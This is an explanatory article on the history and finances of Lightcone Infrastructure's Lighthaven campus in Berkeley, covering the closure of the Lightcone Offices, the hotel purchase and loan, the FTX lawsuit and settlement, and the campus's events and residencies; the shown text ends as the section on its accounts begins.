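# Lightcone Infrastructure after the Lightcone Offices: the Lighthaven campus in Berkeley

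## Why did Lightcone close its offices and take on a hotel?

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, led by Oliver Habryka. It runs LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence, and Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet that it rents out for conferences and residential programs. From August 2021 to March 2023, Lightcone also ran the Lightcone Offices, a free workspace in downtown Berkeley for people trying to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Lightcone bought Lighthaven, formerly a hotel called the Rose Garden Inn, while the offices were still open.

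Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about clear thinking and about AI as a threat to human survival, started LessWrong in 2009, long before the organization that now runs it existed. The people maintaining the site drifted away a few years later. Habryka wrote that the forum was basically dead by 2016, in a funding application on Manifund, a website where charitable projects look for donors. Habryka rebuilt the software in 2017 and recruited a team. The site's readers and writers, their friends, and the groups they founded make up the rationality community, which has one of its main centers in Berkeley. It overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

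The team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in September 2021. It was legally a project of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning in workshops, until Lightcone set up its own charity.

### From a forum to an office

Each year the team interviewed LessWrong's main contributors about what held them back. Around 2020, contributors stopped talking about the website and said they wanted to find collaborators and get fast, detailed feedback on half-formed ideas. Habryka concluded that new forum features would not give them either. The pandemic also created an opportunity, since many people had left the Bay Area and would soon decide where to live next.

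In 2021 Lightcone held a retreat for about 80 people at a ranch with five buildings around a large field. On the last day the organizers asked guests whether they would want a permanent campus. Habryka recalls that 75 to 80 percent said they would seriously consider moving for one. He knew the group was biased, because they had just spent a year and a half at home. Lightcone looked into the Presidio, a federal park in San Francisco, and Treasure Island, in the middle of the bay, but settled on Berkeley because the people it wanted to attract already lived nearby.

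Opening an office was the quick way for Lightcone to find out whether anyone would come. It rented space from WeWork, which lets furnished offices on short terms, and had the office running within three weeks. Members got food, staff who handled practical problems, and the company of others in the field. FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there, alongside independent researchers and participants in training programs.

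Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace (2023), in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, put monthly costs at $70,000 for rent, about $35,000 for food and drink and about $5,000 for contractors, plus perhaps $75,000 a year of the core team's time. That adds up to roughly $1.4 million a year. Somewhat more than 100 people had near-permanent access, so the offices cost up to $14,000 a year per regular member. Counting guests and partygoers, between 500 and 600 people used the offices at some point. Habryka and Pace conceded that the rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be. Lightcone had spent about a year looking for a long-term home and often wanted to be able to leave within two months.

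### What the hotel was for

The long-term home was the Rose Garden Inn, which had several buildings and about 40 rooms. Lightcone at first planned to move its offices there. Habryka said Lightcone intended the inn to be a retreat venue, an office and a community space in one, in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, an EA Forum discussion held after the offices closed.

Habryka's original reasoning was largely about rent. For most of the summer of 2022, Lightcone rented two WeWork floors, totaling 14,000 square feet, at a rate of about $1.2 million a year. The hotel had about 20,000 square feet indoors, plus usable grounds, and Habryka estimated in 2023 that it would cost about $1.15 million a year, assuming the property gained 5 percent in value annually. A reader who had recently looked for office space in Berkeley objected that WeWork charges a premium for flexibility, and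 that an ordinary lease on 20,000 square feet listed at $780,000 to $900,000 a year. Habryka agreed that this was also a reasonable comparison, though the lower figure left out utilities and services. The hotel was therefore a good deal compared with WeWork but a doubtful one compared with an ordinary lease, so the case for it had to rest partly on things an ordinary office could not provide.

One of those was separate buildings. The offices existed partly to help newcomers find mentors, but Habryka wrote in the Manifund application that mixing newcomers with established researchers had gone badly. The researchers felt overwhelmed whenever a program brought in a crowd, and some of the young arrivals idolized them. Putting the two groups on separate floors of an office block would have kept them from meeting at all. With several buildings around a shared courtyard, Lightcone could run a program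 in one while researchers worked undisturbed in another, and people would still run into each other outside.

Before the sale went through, the hotel had already become an example of EA money out of control. The 2022 LessWrong essay *my emotional reaction to the current funding situation* is by someone who had lived cheaply for a year before winning a grant to do AI safety research. They learned of the grant during a retreat in the Bay Area, to which organizers had flown them with all expenses paid. The price posted on the inside of their hotel room door was $500 a night, and they soon heard that people close to EA were buying the hotel.

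Habryka replied that the Rose Garden Inn was "super run down" and had rented rooms for as little as $70 a night during the pandemic, among the lowest rates in Berkeley. The $500 was a rack rate, the official maximum that hotels post and almost nobody pays. Another visitor thought they remembered such a sign and had assumed it dated from when the inn was doing better. The author corrected the essay to say that surely no one paid that price and that the account of the purchase was hearsay.

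The $500 figure was wrong, but Habryka himself said that most of the essay's points still stood. A LessWrong moderator who called the price a simple mistake also noted that EA projects in the area did spend very freely and that events in Berkeley had often used rooms at about $230 a night. A low room rate also doesn't make a $16.5 million property a thrifty purchase. The hotel's bad condition was a good answer to the charge of luxury, but in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* Habryka blamed mold and water damage for pushing up the cost of the renovation.

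### The closure

Lightcone had already bought the hotel when it announced that its offices would close. It had planned to move the office there, and it gave up that plan. Habryka wrote a long list of doubts about his own field in October 2022, and he dates the hotel purchase to before November. On November 11, FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable arm had been funding Lightcone, filed for bankruptcy. Pace told the office's members on January 26, 2023 that it would close, and in February he copied his message into LessWrong's *open and welcome thread february 2023* (2023). A longer explanation followed in March, and the offices shut on Friday, March 24.

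Habryka and Pace had different reasons. Pace later told a reader that he had thought the offices were worth running for most of the time they were open, and that he wanted to stop mainly because the team could be building something better. Habryka had come to doubt that the offices were doing any good.

Some of the reasons Pace gave in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* were practical. He felt he had to spend at least a fifth of his week in a space, and ideally half, to run it well, and Lightcone now had two spaces. An office was also hard to experiment with, because once Lightcone had promised people a desk, it could do little except keep the place running and stay out of their way.

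Pace was also disappointed in what the offices had produced. Many participants in SERI MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, had spent two and a half months there. He thought a four-day workshop would have been a better way to pick out the few worth a larger investment. In his view, members did little for one another, with exceptions such as a series of math talks, and few new projects came out of the offices except between people who already had a long history together. He said he would rather have something like an ongoing festival of workshops and retreats, perhaps with a small office for independent researchers.

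Habryka worried more about social damage. He feared that by deciding who got in, Lightcone had entrenched a social hierarchy that had little to do with anything he valued. He admitted that he had given in to pressure to keep out interesting but slightly awkward people, and thought this was "probably a terrible mistake." Several researchers had told him that they thought more clearly away from Berkeley, though he did not know whether their work showed this.

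Habryka's main argument was roughly that an office that helps nearly everyone in a field is worth about as much as the field itself. Lightcone's free desks and lunches sped up the work of the EA and AI safety community, which was good if the community was broadly on track but bad if it was doing harm. Habryka had begun to take the possibility of harm seriously before FTX failed. The failure made him take it much more seriously, because he saw the company's dishonesty as fairly typical of how the community dealt with the world.

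Habryka also cited the substantial part that people worried about AI had played in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies now racing to build it. Safety researchers had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. He guessed that this had made AI products easier to sell and so drawn in a great deal of investment. He also suspected that a lot of supposed safety research was done to make the field look respectable. He repeatedly said he was unsure of all this, and he wondered whether he partly just felt alienated because his social circle had turned professional.

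One reader was puzzled that Lightcone would close an office in 2023 because the community might have sped up the creation of OpenAI more than seven years earlier. I think Pace's account of whom Lightcone let in best explains the connection.

 

Lightcone had admitted people whose work it respected and people in good standing in EA, meaning those with widely read research or major grants from funders such as FTX. Pace wrote in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that good standing had dominated his choices over the previous year, and that more and more of the people who had it did not seem to him to care much about ethics or to have done great work. Lightcone was therefore adopting the community's judgment of who mattered. Someone in the discussion pointed out that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, would probably have got a desk if the offices had existed when he was starting out and he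 had asked for one.

### A survey from the office years

There is very little evidence from outside Lightcone on whether the offices helped anyone. The closest is a 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large grantmaker that was funding Lightcone at the time. Open Philanthropy asked people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers. In one part, respondents were asked about a long list of named programs and then about which four had mattered most. Lightcone's work other than LessWrong got about 15 mentions, compared with about 40 for LessWrong excluding Yudkowsky's writing and about 125 for 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity.

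In another question, respondents named their top four influences without a list to choose from. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a member of the grantmaker's staff, reports that 15 of the 329 respondents named Lightcone, and 12 of those mentions were for LessWrong. Hardly anyone named Lightcone's offline work unless they saw it on a list.

Even the higher figure is hard to attribute to the offices, because Lightcone's offline work in those years also included retreats and Icecone, a two-week program for about 60 students in December 2021. Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI for 80,000 Hours, says in the same essay that he left Icecone convinced he should do something about the problem. A respondent like him would count toward Lightcone's total even if he had never worked from the offices.

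The grantmaker also found its respondents partly through organizations that recruit and train people for the field, so the survey leans toward people whom such programs had helped. It was unlikely to include anyone whom the offices put off or turned away. Counting career influences also could not have settled Habryka's doubt. He questioned whether drawing people into AI safety was good for the world, not whether Lightcone had done so.

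### Why Lightcone kept the hotel

The offices might have been doing harm, yet Lightcone took on a bigger and more expensive space for much the same people. Habryka acknowledged in mid-2023 that FTX's collapse had made the plans for the hotel much less straightforward, but he still thought that newcomers to AI safety learned best from mentors in the same room. He also wanted a culture more clearly separate from EA's and harder for bad actors to exploit, and believed that owning the building would help. Short events would bring many people to the hotel, and Lightcone could invite a few of them to stay, whereas the offices had committed it to a large group from the start.

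About two years after the offices closed, a reader asked whether Lighthaven was basically the offices again with higher production values. The first difference Habryka named was that Lightcone now charged for most things, which had made people's dealings with it "a lot less weird and sycophantic."

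## How were the purchase and renovation paid for, and what did FTX's collapse cost?

Charging customers also helps Lightcone pay for the building. It bought the Rose Garden Inn for $16.5 million in November 2022 with a $20 million loan, which left $3.5 million for renovation. It owes $1 million a year in interest. The lender is Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company belonging to Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and later became a major donor to AI safety.

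### The loan

The inn was not for sale. According to *Lighthaven DC*, a 2026 study of whether someone could open a similar venue in Washington, Lightcone searched satellite pictures of the East Bay for promising properties and then approached the inn's owners. The purchase included a hotel license, and the site already had commercial zoning and a history of hosting events. On a residential site, Lightcone would have needed a vote of the Berkeley city council, which would have added at least a year and might have failed.

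The loan is interest-only, so Lightcone pays $1 million a year (5 percent of $20 million) and the debt stays at $20 million. On an ordinary 30-year mortgage at the same rate, it would pay about $1.29 million a year and own the campus outright at the end. Lightcone therefore saves nearly $300,000 a year, but unless Tallinn forgives the debt, it will eventually have to repay the $20 million, refinance or sell the campus.

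In California, the usual security for a property loan is a deed of trust. The borrower transfers legal title to a neutral third party, the trustee, but keeps the use of the property. If the borrower stops paying, the trustee can sell the property on the lender's behalf, usually without going to court. Once the borrower repays the loan, the trustee returns the title. A deed of trust often comes with an assignment of rents, which lets the lender collect the property's rental income after a default.

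An assignment of rents in Alameda County's records links Slimrock to the hotel. A LessWrong reader noticed this, concluded that Slimrock was probably the lender, and posted a question titled *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*. The reader had also found Slimrock on a list of creditors in the FTX bankruptcy and wondered why Lightcone hadn't used a more ordinary lender, but nobody replied.

The creditor list is no sign that FTX's money reached Lightcone through Slimrock, because a creditor of FTX is someone to whom FTX owed money. There was also a simple reason to avoid an ordinary lender, since banks seldom lend more than a property costs and Slimrock lent 21 percent more. Lightcone later had trouble getting a bank loan even on a neighboring building that it owned outright, because banks found its legal structure unusual.

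### Who owns the campus

Lightcone was still legally a project of CFAR in 2022, so it was CFAR that bought the hotel. CFAR's annual tax filing, the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, lists the purchase among its 2022 activities. CFAR's liabilities rose that year from $1.2 million to $21.4 million.

CFAR held the property through a subsidiary, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, according to court filings described in Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024). Habryka wrote in 2024 that a separate nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., had never done anything, though he had put $50 in its bank account.

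The hotel stayed on CFAR's books for some time. ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality*, a collection of the charity's tax figures, shows liabilities of $23.6 million at the end of 2023. Lucidodata's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists assets of $23 million for 2024, about five times what CFAR had before the purchase. CFAR therefore probably still owned the hotel then.

By 2026 Lighthaven LLC, which belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, owned the campus, according to *Lighthaven DC*. The LLC may be the old company under a new name. Either way, Lightcone's own charity now owns the campus through it, and Tallinn's company is only the lender.

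### The renovation

The people who had rebuilt LessWrong ran the renovation themselves, and it took about a year. Habryka prefers to hire generalists and move them between projects, and he saw the renovation as proof that this works. He said the quality was beyond anything else he had seen in the field.

The mold and water damage helped push the cost of the renovation to around the 85th percentile of Habryka's estimates. He had thought there was only about a 15 percent chance that it would cost that much or more.

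Lightcone also needs the city's permission for most improvements, some repairs and occupancy. Owners often can't bring a historic building fully up to modern code, so inspectors have to judge how much improvement to demand. *Lighthaven DC* suggests that neighbors' annoyance about guests' parking can affect these decisions, though it isn't supposed to.

Habryka has put the cost of the renovation at about $6 million in one place and at $7 million to $8 million in another. The larger figure includes $1.2 million for the building next door, without which it would be $5.8 million to $6.8 million. Slimrock's loan covered $3.5 million of this. Most of the other $3 million or so came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process that mainly distributes Tallinn's money. In all, Lightcone spent roughly $24 million on the hotel, the renovation and the building next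 door, and most of that came from Tallinn in loans or grants.

### FTX's grants and the lawsuit

Habryka says FTX never gave Lightcone money directly for Lighthaven, but encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. He therefore never meant the campus to break even, and expected donors to cover a shortfall every year.

FTX gave Lightcone about $4 million in grants during 2022. According to Habryka, this mostly paid for the Lightcone Offices, LessWrong and a related site for technical research, the AI Alignment Forum. FTX also put up a $1 million deposit for the hotel. An escrow company held the deposit and was due to return it around November 4, when the sale closed. FTX went bankrupt a week later. Habryka's contacts there were gone, and the escrow company couldn't reach the FTX affiliate that had sent the money.

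A bankrupt company's estate collects whatever it can for the company's creditors. US law lets the estate reclaim many payments the company made in the two years before it filed, if the company made them to cheat its creditors or got too little in return while insolvent. Charities are especially exposed because a donor normally gets nothing of financial value for a gift. This is true even if the charity acted in good faith or has already spent the money. Lightcone received all its money from FTX between March and October 2022, within that two-year period.

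One reader asked why Lightcone hadn't given its FTX money back. Habryka replied that by the time the fraud came to light, Lightcone had spent the money or committed it in contracts. After paying for the renovation, it ran out of money in early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. He had asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to return to FTX's creditors, but Open Philanthropy refused, and SFF gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts. So although the FTX grants had paid for other things, the renovation was part of the reason Lightcone had nothing left to return.

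CFAR ignored the estate for months in 2023 and responded only after the estate filed a motion in October, according to the filings described by Protos. Habryka admitted ignoring some of the letters. He had spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, who all told him to wait. He later thought this had been "kind of a mistake," and said following a lawyer's advice was generally a bad excuse for immoral behavior, though he did not feel very guilty about it.

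Lightcone eventually offered the estate about $700,000, out of roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. That came to 17.5 cents for each dollar of grants. The estate rejected the offer and made no counteroffer.

FTX sued on May 13, 2024, in the Delaware bankruptcy court. PacerMonitor's docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists the suit as case 24-50066, part of FTX's main bankruptcy case, 22-11068. The defendants were CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., Lightcone Rose Garden LLC and the FTX Foundation.

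The estate sought to recover about $4.9 million. Protos describes the $1 million deposit as an additional claim, but the $4.9 million matches Habryka's figures only if it includes the deposit. The estate called the deposit a loan that Lightcone had failed to repay. Habryka answered that Lightcone had never received the money and that the escrow company was probably still holding it.

Habryka also said that no FTX funds went into buying Lighthaven. That appears to be literally true, since Slimrock's loan covered the whole price. But FTX did help Lightcone get the hotel, because a deposit secures a deal until it closes.

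Readers disagreed with Habryka about how much a charity in this position should have to return. One pointed out that Effective Ventures, a pair of charities at the center of EA, had paid the estate as much as FTX had given them in 2022. Habryka thought bankruptcy law was too harsh on nonprofits. A 1998 law protects some donations by individuals, and he wanted it to cover donations by companies and foundations too.

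Another reader replied that this wouldn't have helped Lightcone, because the law doesn't protect gifts made with intent to defraud creditors. The reader also argued that a shorter period for reclaiming gifts would encourage owners of failing companies to give away money they owed to others. The reader added that the charity had at least got some useful work out of the grants, while FTX's victims had got nothing. Habryka agreed that the policy question was difficult and said he couldn't discuss it much during the lawsuit.

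Lightcone and the FTX estate had settled by late 2024. Lightcone returned around half of the $4 million FTX had granted it, or about $2 million, and spent another 15 percent, or about $600,000, on legal fees. That left about $1.4 million to cover work that had cost nearly $4 million.

Tallinn and an associated company, Survival and Flourishing Corp., provided $1.7 million toward the settlement as an advance on future donations. Tallinn chose to recover only $1.29 million because he thought the lower figure was fairer, so the other $410,000 was effectively a gift. Until he has recovered the $1.29 million, he expects to pay only half of whatever SFF recommends for Lightcone, so SFF would have to recommend $2.58 million before Lightcone could get full grants again.

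The lawsuit also took up most of Habryka's energy for a year. Meanwhile, Lightcone's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million, though FTX was not the only funder Lightcone had lost.

### Was the campus cheaper than the offices?

In 2024 a reader asked Habryka whether Lighthaven was still cheaper than the offices after including setup costs. He first added about $3 million in renovation grants to $1.5 million in operating losses. Keeping the offices would have cost around $2 million over the same period, so Lightcone was about $2.5 million worse off.

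That sum leaves out the $20 million loan because Habryka assumed the campus was worth as much as Lightcone owed on it. He thought an ordinary hotel buyer might pay only about $15 million, and using that price would change the sum substantially.

| | Campus worth $20M | Campus worth $15M |
|---|---|---|
| Grants spent on renovation | $3M | $3M |
| Operating losses | $1.5M | $1.5M |
| Debt beyond the campus's value | $0 | $5M |
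| Cost of keeping the offices | −$2M | −$2M |
| Extra cost of the campus | $2.5M | $7.5M |

The lower price is $1.5 million less than Lightcone paid for the inn before fixing it up. Habryka says this is because a hotel company would turn the property back into a standard hotel and throw away most of the improvements. If Lightcone sold at that price, it would still owe Slimrock $5 million.

Habryka preferred the $20 million figure because Lightcone had shown that the property worked as a conference venue, and another owner could presumably use it for weddings or corporate events. He accepted that reasonable people could disagree. According to *Lighthaven DC*, events and hotel stays brought in an operating profit of about $850,000 in 2025. A buyer who paid $20 million would earn about 4.25 percent a year at that level of profit, less than the interest rate on Lightcone's loan.

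A commercial owner could charge more, since Lightcone gives many groups discounts and lets some use the campus for free. But many regular customers come because of Lightcone and the people around it, and a new owner might lose them. Twenty million dollars therefore looks like an optimistic but possible price.

Habryka's $2 million figure for the offices also assumes that they cost roughly $1 million a year, but the figures that he and Pace published in 2023 come to about $1.4 million. At that rate, keeping the offices from their closure until the end of 2024 would have cost nearly $2.5 million, which improves the comparison for the campus by about $500,000. But the comparison treats the campus and the offices as equally useful over that period, and the campus was out of operation for a substantial part of 2024. Habryka had also come to doubt that the offices were worth running. If Lightcone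 would have closed them anyway, giving them up saved it nothing, and the campus cost it $4.5 million even at the higher valuation.

In 2024, Habryka guessed that Lighthaven would have made sense even without FTX, judging by how it had turned out. But he didn't think anyone would have funded it in advance, because donors would have been far less willing to take the risk without FTX. He thought the project could easily have gone much worse.

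## What is Lighthaven used for, and who still works there long-term?

Most people come to Lighthaven for a few days or weeks. A few researchers work there long-term, far fewer than had desks at the Lightcone Offices.

Habryka opened the campus to paying customers at the end of September 2023 with the announcement *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*. The campus had seven buildings, which Lightcone had named in alphabetical order from the Atrium to the Guesthouse. Most had bedrooms and meeting rooms. The Extension had a gym and a room for 60 people, the Farmhouse had an outdoor bar, and the Guesthouse was a block away.

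Retreats and conferences cost roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, so a group of 50 would have paid $15,000 to $37,500 for three days. Parties cost $25 to $75 per person. Lightcone gave discounts to groups whose work it thought was good for the world, and might charge others more if their best alternative was much more expensive.

Lighthaven now advertises about 40 bedrooms with up to 80 beds, and conferences of up to 500 people. The indoor conference space holds only 140, so larger events depend on the gardens. That works in Berkeley, where most of the rain falls between December and March. *Lighthaven DC*, which was started in a Lighthaven gazebo on a warm February day, says organizers in Washington couldn't plan on using outdoor space in the same way.

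### Why there are so many nooks

Habryka based much of the design on the work of Christopher Alexander, an architect best known for *A Pattern Language*, a book about what makes buildings and towns good to live in. Habryka was especially concerned with the size of conversations. At an ordinary conference, people mostly talk in hallways, where they have to stand and nothing stops a group from growing to 20 or more people, most of whom can only listen.

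Habryka wanted people to talk in groups of two to six, so Lightcone filled the buildings and gardens with small seating areas that stop being comfortable at about eight people. When an area is full, newcomers have to start another conversation elsewhere. The groups get some privacy, but guests can still easily find anyone they are looking for.

By late 2024, guests had rated the campus 9.4 out of 10 on average at conferences that asked about the venue. They weren't comparing group sizes, though, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the nooks work as Habryka intended. The layout is a drawback for large sessions. *Lighthaven DC* estimates that a conference venue needs about a quarter of its program space in a single room. Lighthaven's largest gathering place holds about 300 people, and the most popular sessions at its biggest events strain its capacity.

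### From desks to short visits

In late 2024 Habryka described how he hoped the campus would find and keep good people. Many would come for a weekend event. Some would return for a several-week program, some of those would stay for a few months as visiting fellows, and a few would work there for years. He compared the visitors to a river and the people who stayed to the sediment that builds up its shore.

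By then Lightcone had concentrated on the weekend events and the multi-week programs. Habryka named only six people whom the campus supported permanently: John Wentworth, David Lorell, Adam Scholl, Aysja Johnson, Gene Smith and Ben Korpan. When the campus opened, he had expected the number of people working there to grow. In 2025 he estimated that it had 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's staff. Lightcone's core team was about seven people, which leaves perhaps 3 to 13 outsiders, compared with more than 100 regulars at the offices.

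There are also some signs of the months-long visits that Habryka wanted. A reader of Lightcone's December 2025 fundraising appeal knew of writers who had used something like a visiting position at Lighthaven as a first step in moving to the Bay Area. In June 2026, *Lighthaven DC* listed scholars-in-residence, medium-term lodging and office space among the campus's uses. Lightcone seemed to be renting out the offices at cost. The study doesn't name or count the tenants, so it's hard to tell whether the long-term group has grown since 2025.

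Some of the original offices may have become bedrooms. In 2023, the front of a building called the Den had seven rooms for offices or events. Peerspace's *Lighthaven*, a listing on an hourly venue-hire website, describes the front of the same building, now called Darwin Den, as six bedrooms or small session rooms. This is weak evidence by itself, because a listing for people hiring event venues might leave out offices. But a member of Lightcone's staff has also said that the bookings are basically for conferences and residencies, not office space. Groups had booked 41 of the previous 52 weekends.

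People can occasionally pay to work at Lighthaven. In December 2025, it sold day passes for $30 and passes for the whole month for $500, and rented rooms for $85 to $390 a night. But much of the field now works in another Berkeley building, Constellation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 406*.

*Lighthaven DC* gives a reason for Lightcone not to compete with Constellation. People leave a shared office both when their project fails and when it succeeds and outgrows the space, so the operator constantly has to find new tenants. Most shared offices in this community therefore need donations to stay open.

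Lightcone has almost entirely stopped giving researchers a place to work every day. Lighthaven now hosts something close to the ongoing festival of workshops and retreats that Pace had wanted instead.

### The plan for an institute

Habryka at one point wanted to bring many more researchers to the campus. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed in 2024 after the university stopped it from hiring and raising money. FHI's researchers worked on very broad questions about humanity's future, and Habryka thought it was one of the best intellectual institutions in history. He saw no other place where people could do that kind of work together with proper support, and began planning what he jokingly called an "FHI of the West."

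He first considered launching it in one big push. By the end of the year he had decided to build it slowly, either as part of Lightcone or with Lightcone's help. The FTX lawsuit had held him back, because a new institute would have been a bad fit for an organization being sued. Once the lawsuit was over, he hoped to resume the plan.

Lightcone's plans a year later did not include the institute, and a reader asked what had happened to it. Habryka said he was still thinking about it, but that "FHI of the West" was probably the wrong framing and he didn't yet know how to describe what he wanted instead. Another reader thought it was already happening piecemeal, through the resident scholars. That seems generous, since FHI hired people to work on a shared set of questions, whereas the six residents of 2024 were individuals and pairs with a place to work.

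### Festivals and residencies

Outside organizations run most of the events at Lighthaven, but Lightcone started two of its own. One is LessOnline, a weekend festival for bloggers and their readers. Shortly before the first festival in 2024, 270 people were due to attend, according to *LessOnline Festival Updates Thread*. More than 600 came in 2025, and the 360 who filled in a feedback form rated the festival 8.5 out of 10 on average and the venue 9.1.

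Habryka took the 9.1 as a good sign that the campus could handle its largest crowd so far. But up to about 40 percent of the guests didn't answer, and they may have enjoyed it less. Lightcone also aims to help humanity get through the arrival of powerful AI, and enjoying a weekend there doesn't necessarily contribute to that.

One guest's account of the 2026 festival, held from June 5 to 7, is more relevant to that aim. In *LessOnline 2026*, the blogger nomagicpill describes leaving with a stronger sense of foreboding about AI than after any earlier event. A session also persuaded the blogger to give $500 to the political campaign of Alex Bores, whom the speakers considered important to AI going well. This is only one person's account, and the blogger had chosen to attend a festival full of people worried about AI.

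Manifest, an outside group's conference on forecasting and prediction markets (where people bet on future events), takes place a week after LessOnline. Its organizers expected 500 to 650 people in 2026. A summer camp at Lighthaven filled the days between the two events. According to *LessOnline ticket sales are live*, a ticket to all three events, which together lasted ten days, cost $1,250 at first and $1,500 later.

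Lightcone's other program is Inkhaven, a month-long residency in which everyone has to publish a blog post every day. *The Inkhaven Residency*, Lightcone's announcement of the first residency, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander as saying that people who write daily nearly always become good at it or have some success. Lightcone planned for about 30 residents in November 2025, and 41 writers paid to come. According to *Every Lighthaven Writing Residency*, a comic piece about the program, all 41 finished and wrote a total of 1.7 million words.

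Inkhaven offers a better test of the campus than guest ratings do. In 2024, Habryka wrote that something would have gone quite wrong if Lighthaven did not benefit LessWrong, and that it would take another two or three years to find out. In November 2025, Inkhaven's writers produced 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong. Their posts averaged 50 karma, the site's measure of readers' votes, compared with 27.8 for everyone else's. They also wrote 11 of the month's top 20 posts, so an Inkhaven post was about three times as likely as any other to reach the top 20.

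The comparison is probably biased in Inkhaven's favor, however. Forty-one people writing daily for 30 days would produce 1,230 posts, and only about a sixth as many appeared on LessWrong. If the writers mostly put their better or more relevant posts there, their average would be higher than that of people who posted everything they wrote. Some were also well-known LessWrong writers before the program. Inkhaven clearly gave the site a lot of popular writing that month, and one reader thought the range of topics had become much more interesting. It's less clear how much living at Lighthaven improved anyone's work.

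Lightcone held a second Inkhaven in April 2026, with about 50 residents. According to Vishal Prasad's *Inkhaven 3* (2026), many of them felt socially isolated and thought they hadn't got to know each other well enough by the end. The campus has many nooks for talking, which may help people who already want to start a conversation but do little for someone who spends the day alone trying to finish a post before midnight.

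The third Inkhaven runs from November 10 to December 11, 2026. Pace had been leaning against holding it because he wanted to work on new projects. Prasad, who had attended both earlier residencies, pressed Lightcone to go ahead and ended up in charge, with Pace as creative director. Prasad expected 40 residents, ten fewer than in April, and planned daily social and literary events to bring them together.

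Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes another residency, in July 2026, in which nearly 60 video creators lived at Lighthaven rent-free for a month and had to post a short video every day or leave. Part of the money came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded by Yudkowsky that warns that AI could wipe out humanity. The writer Aella and Ronny Fernandez, who organized the residency, told the creators they didn't have to make videos about AI. The organizers hoped to befriend people who might become famous and could help later.

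One participant's video about AI got more than 6 million views. It corrected false claims about how much water data centers use rather than warning about extinction. Most participants had no viral video.

Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one arguing against the risk of extinction, although Fernandez said he would have encouraged one. Fernandez worried that participants would feel some pressure to agree with organizers they thought were cool. Habryka had found people less sycophantic once Lightcone charged them, but these participants were staying for free.

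The kind of people Lighthaven hosts has also changed. MATS, the mentoring program that once used the offices, was the campus's largest customer in 2025 but has since left. The month-long programs at Lighthaven in 2026 were for bloggers and video creators, who might explain AI to the public or argue about it but mostly don't do technical research.

### Websites for other organizations

Lightcone's own staff have also shifted toward work for a public audience. In 2025 they designed the website for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, wrote the scenario with Scott Alexander's help. By December 2025 the site had received more than 9 million views, and the US vice president had read *AI 2027*.

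Habryka estimates that Lightcone deserves about 30 percent of the credit for the scenario's impact, based on how much the design contributed to its reach and how hard it would have been to find another team as good. He also thought the scenario had AI advancing too quickly, and said it wasn't obvious that all the attention had done good, though he guessed that it had.

Lightcone then built websites for MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and for *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the Democratic Party could win more elections. The second website took a week and about three all-nighters. The report's writers asked Habryka to make clear that they had hired Lightcone for its skill with websites and did not endorse its other activities or its philosophy.

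### Who may rent the campus?

Lightcone doesn't require its customers at Lighthaven to share its views either. Soon after the campus opened, an employee said they were happy to trade with anyone, whatever their worldview. Sharing Lightcone's views mattered mainly in deciding who got a discount.

Because of this policy, critics of Lightcone's customers have also criticized Lightcone. In June 2024 the *Guardian* reported that Manifest's guests included people with links to eugenics and scientific racism. Manifest's organizers had invited them, but the article also covered Lightcone because it owned the venue and had received money from FTX.

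Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke at a conference at Lighthaven in 2025. Mikhail Samin, who had donated to Lightcone and shared its fears about AI, complained about this in writing that November, as he was starting a residency at Inkhaven. According to Samin, Habryka said he would be fine with AI companies using the campus to recruit people to make AI more capable, though he might charge them more as a kind of tax.

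Samin accepted that some businesses serve everyone. But Lighthaven had asked for donations as a place for improving "humanity's long-term trajectory," and many donors explicitly didn't want AI companies to benefit from it. He wrote that he wouldn't donate to a Marriott just because it was a great venue that had once hosted a good conference. He somewhat regretted his gift to Lighthaven, and said some of his friends regretted theirs.

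In Lightcone's next appeal, Habryka included Samin's recommendation against donating alongside several endorsements. The higher price he had suggested would address part of the objection, because donors would not be subsidizing an AI company that paid well above cost, and its money would help pay for events they did support.

But Samin was also worried about what the company would gain. Habryka believes that Lighthaven makes events much better, presumably including recruiting events. His old doubt about the offices applies here too, since charging an AI company rent wouldn't change what its new employees built. Raising the price alone wouldn't make up for this, because a company would pay extra only to the extent that Lighthaven was better for recruiting than the next-best venue. The more Lightcone could charge, the more it would be helping the company recruit.

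## Does the campus pay its way, and why does Lightcone keep asking for donations?

Lighthaven earns enough to cover its day-to-day costs, but not quite enough to also pay all the interest on its loan. In 2025 it fell about $400,000 short. Lightcone's other work, mainly LessWrong, used another $1.7 million of donations because it brings in very little money.

### The accounts

Habryka originally expected the campus to lose $1 million a year, and so far it has done better than that. The forecasts and 2024 results below come from Lightcone Infrastructure's November 2024 appeal for donations, and the 2025 results come from its December 2025 appeal.

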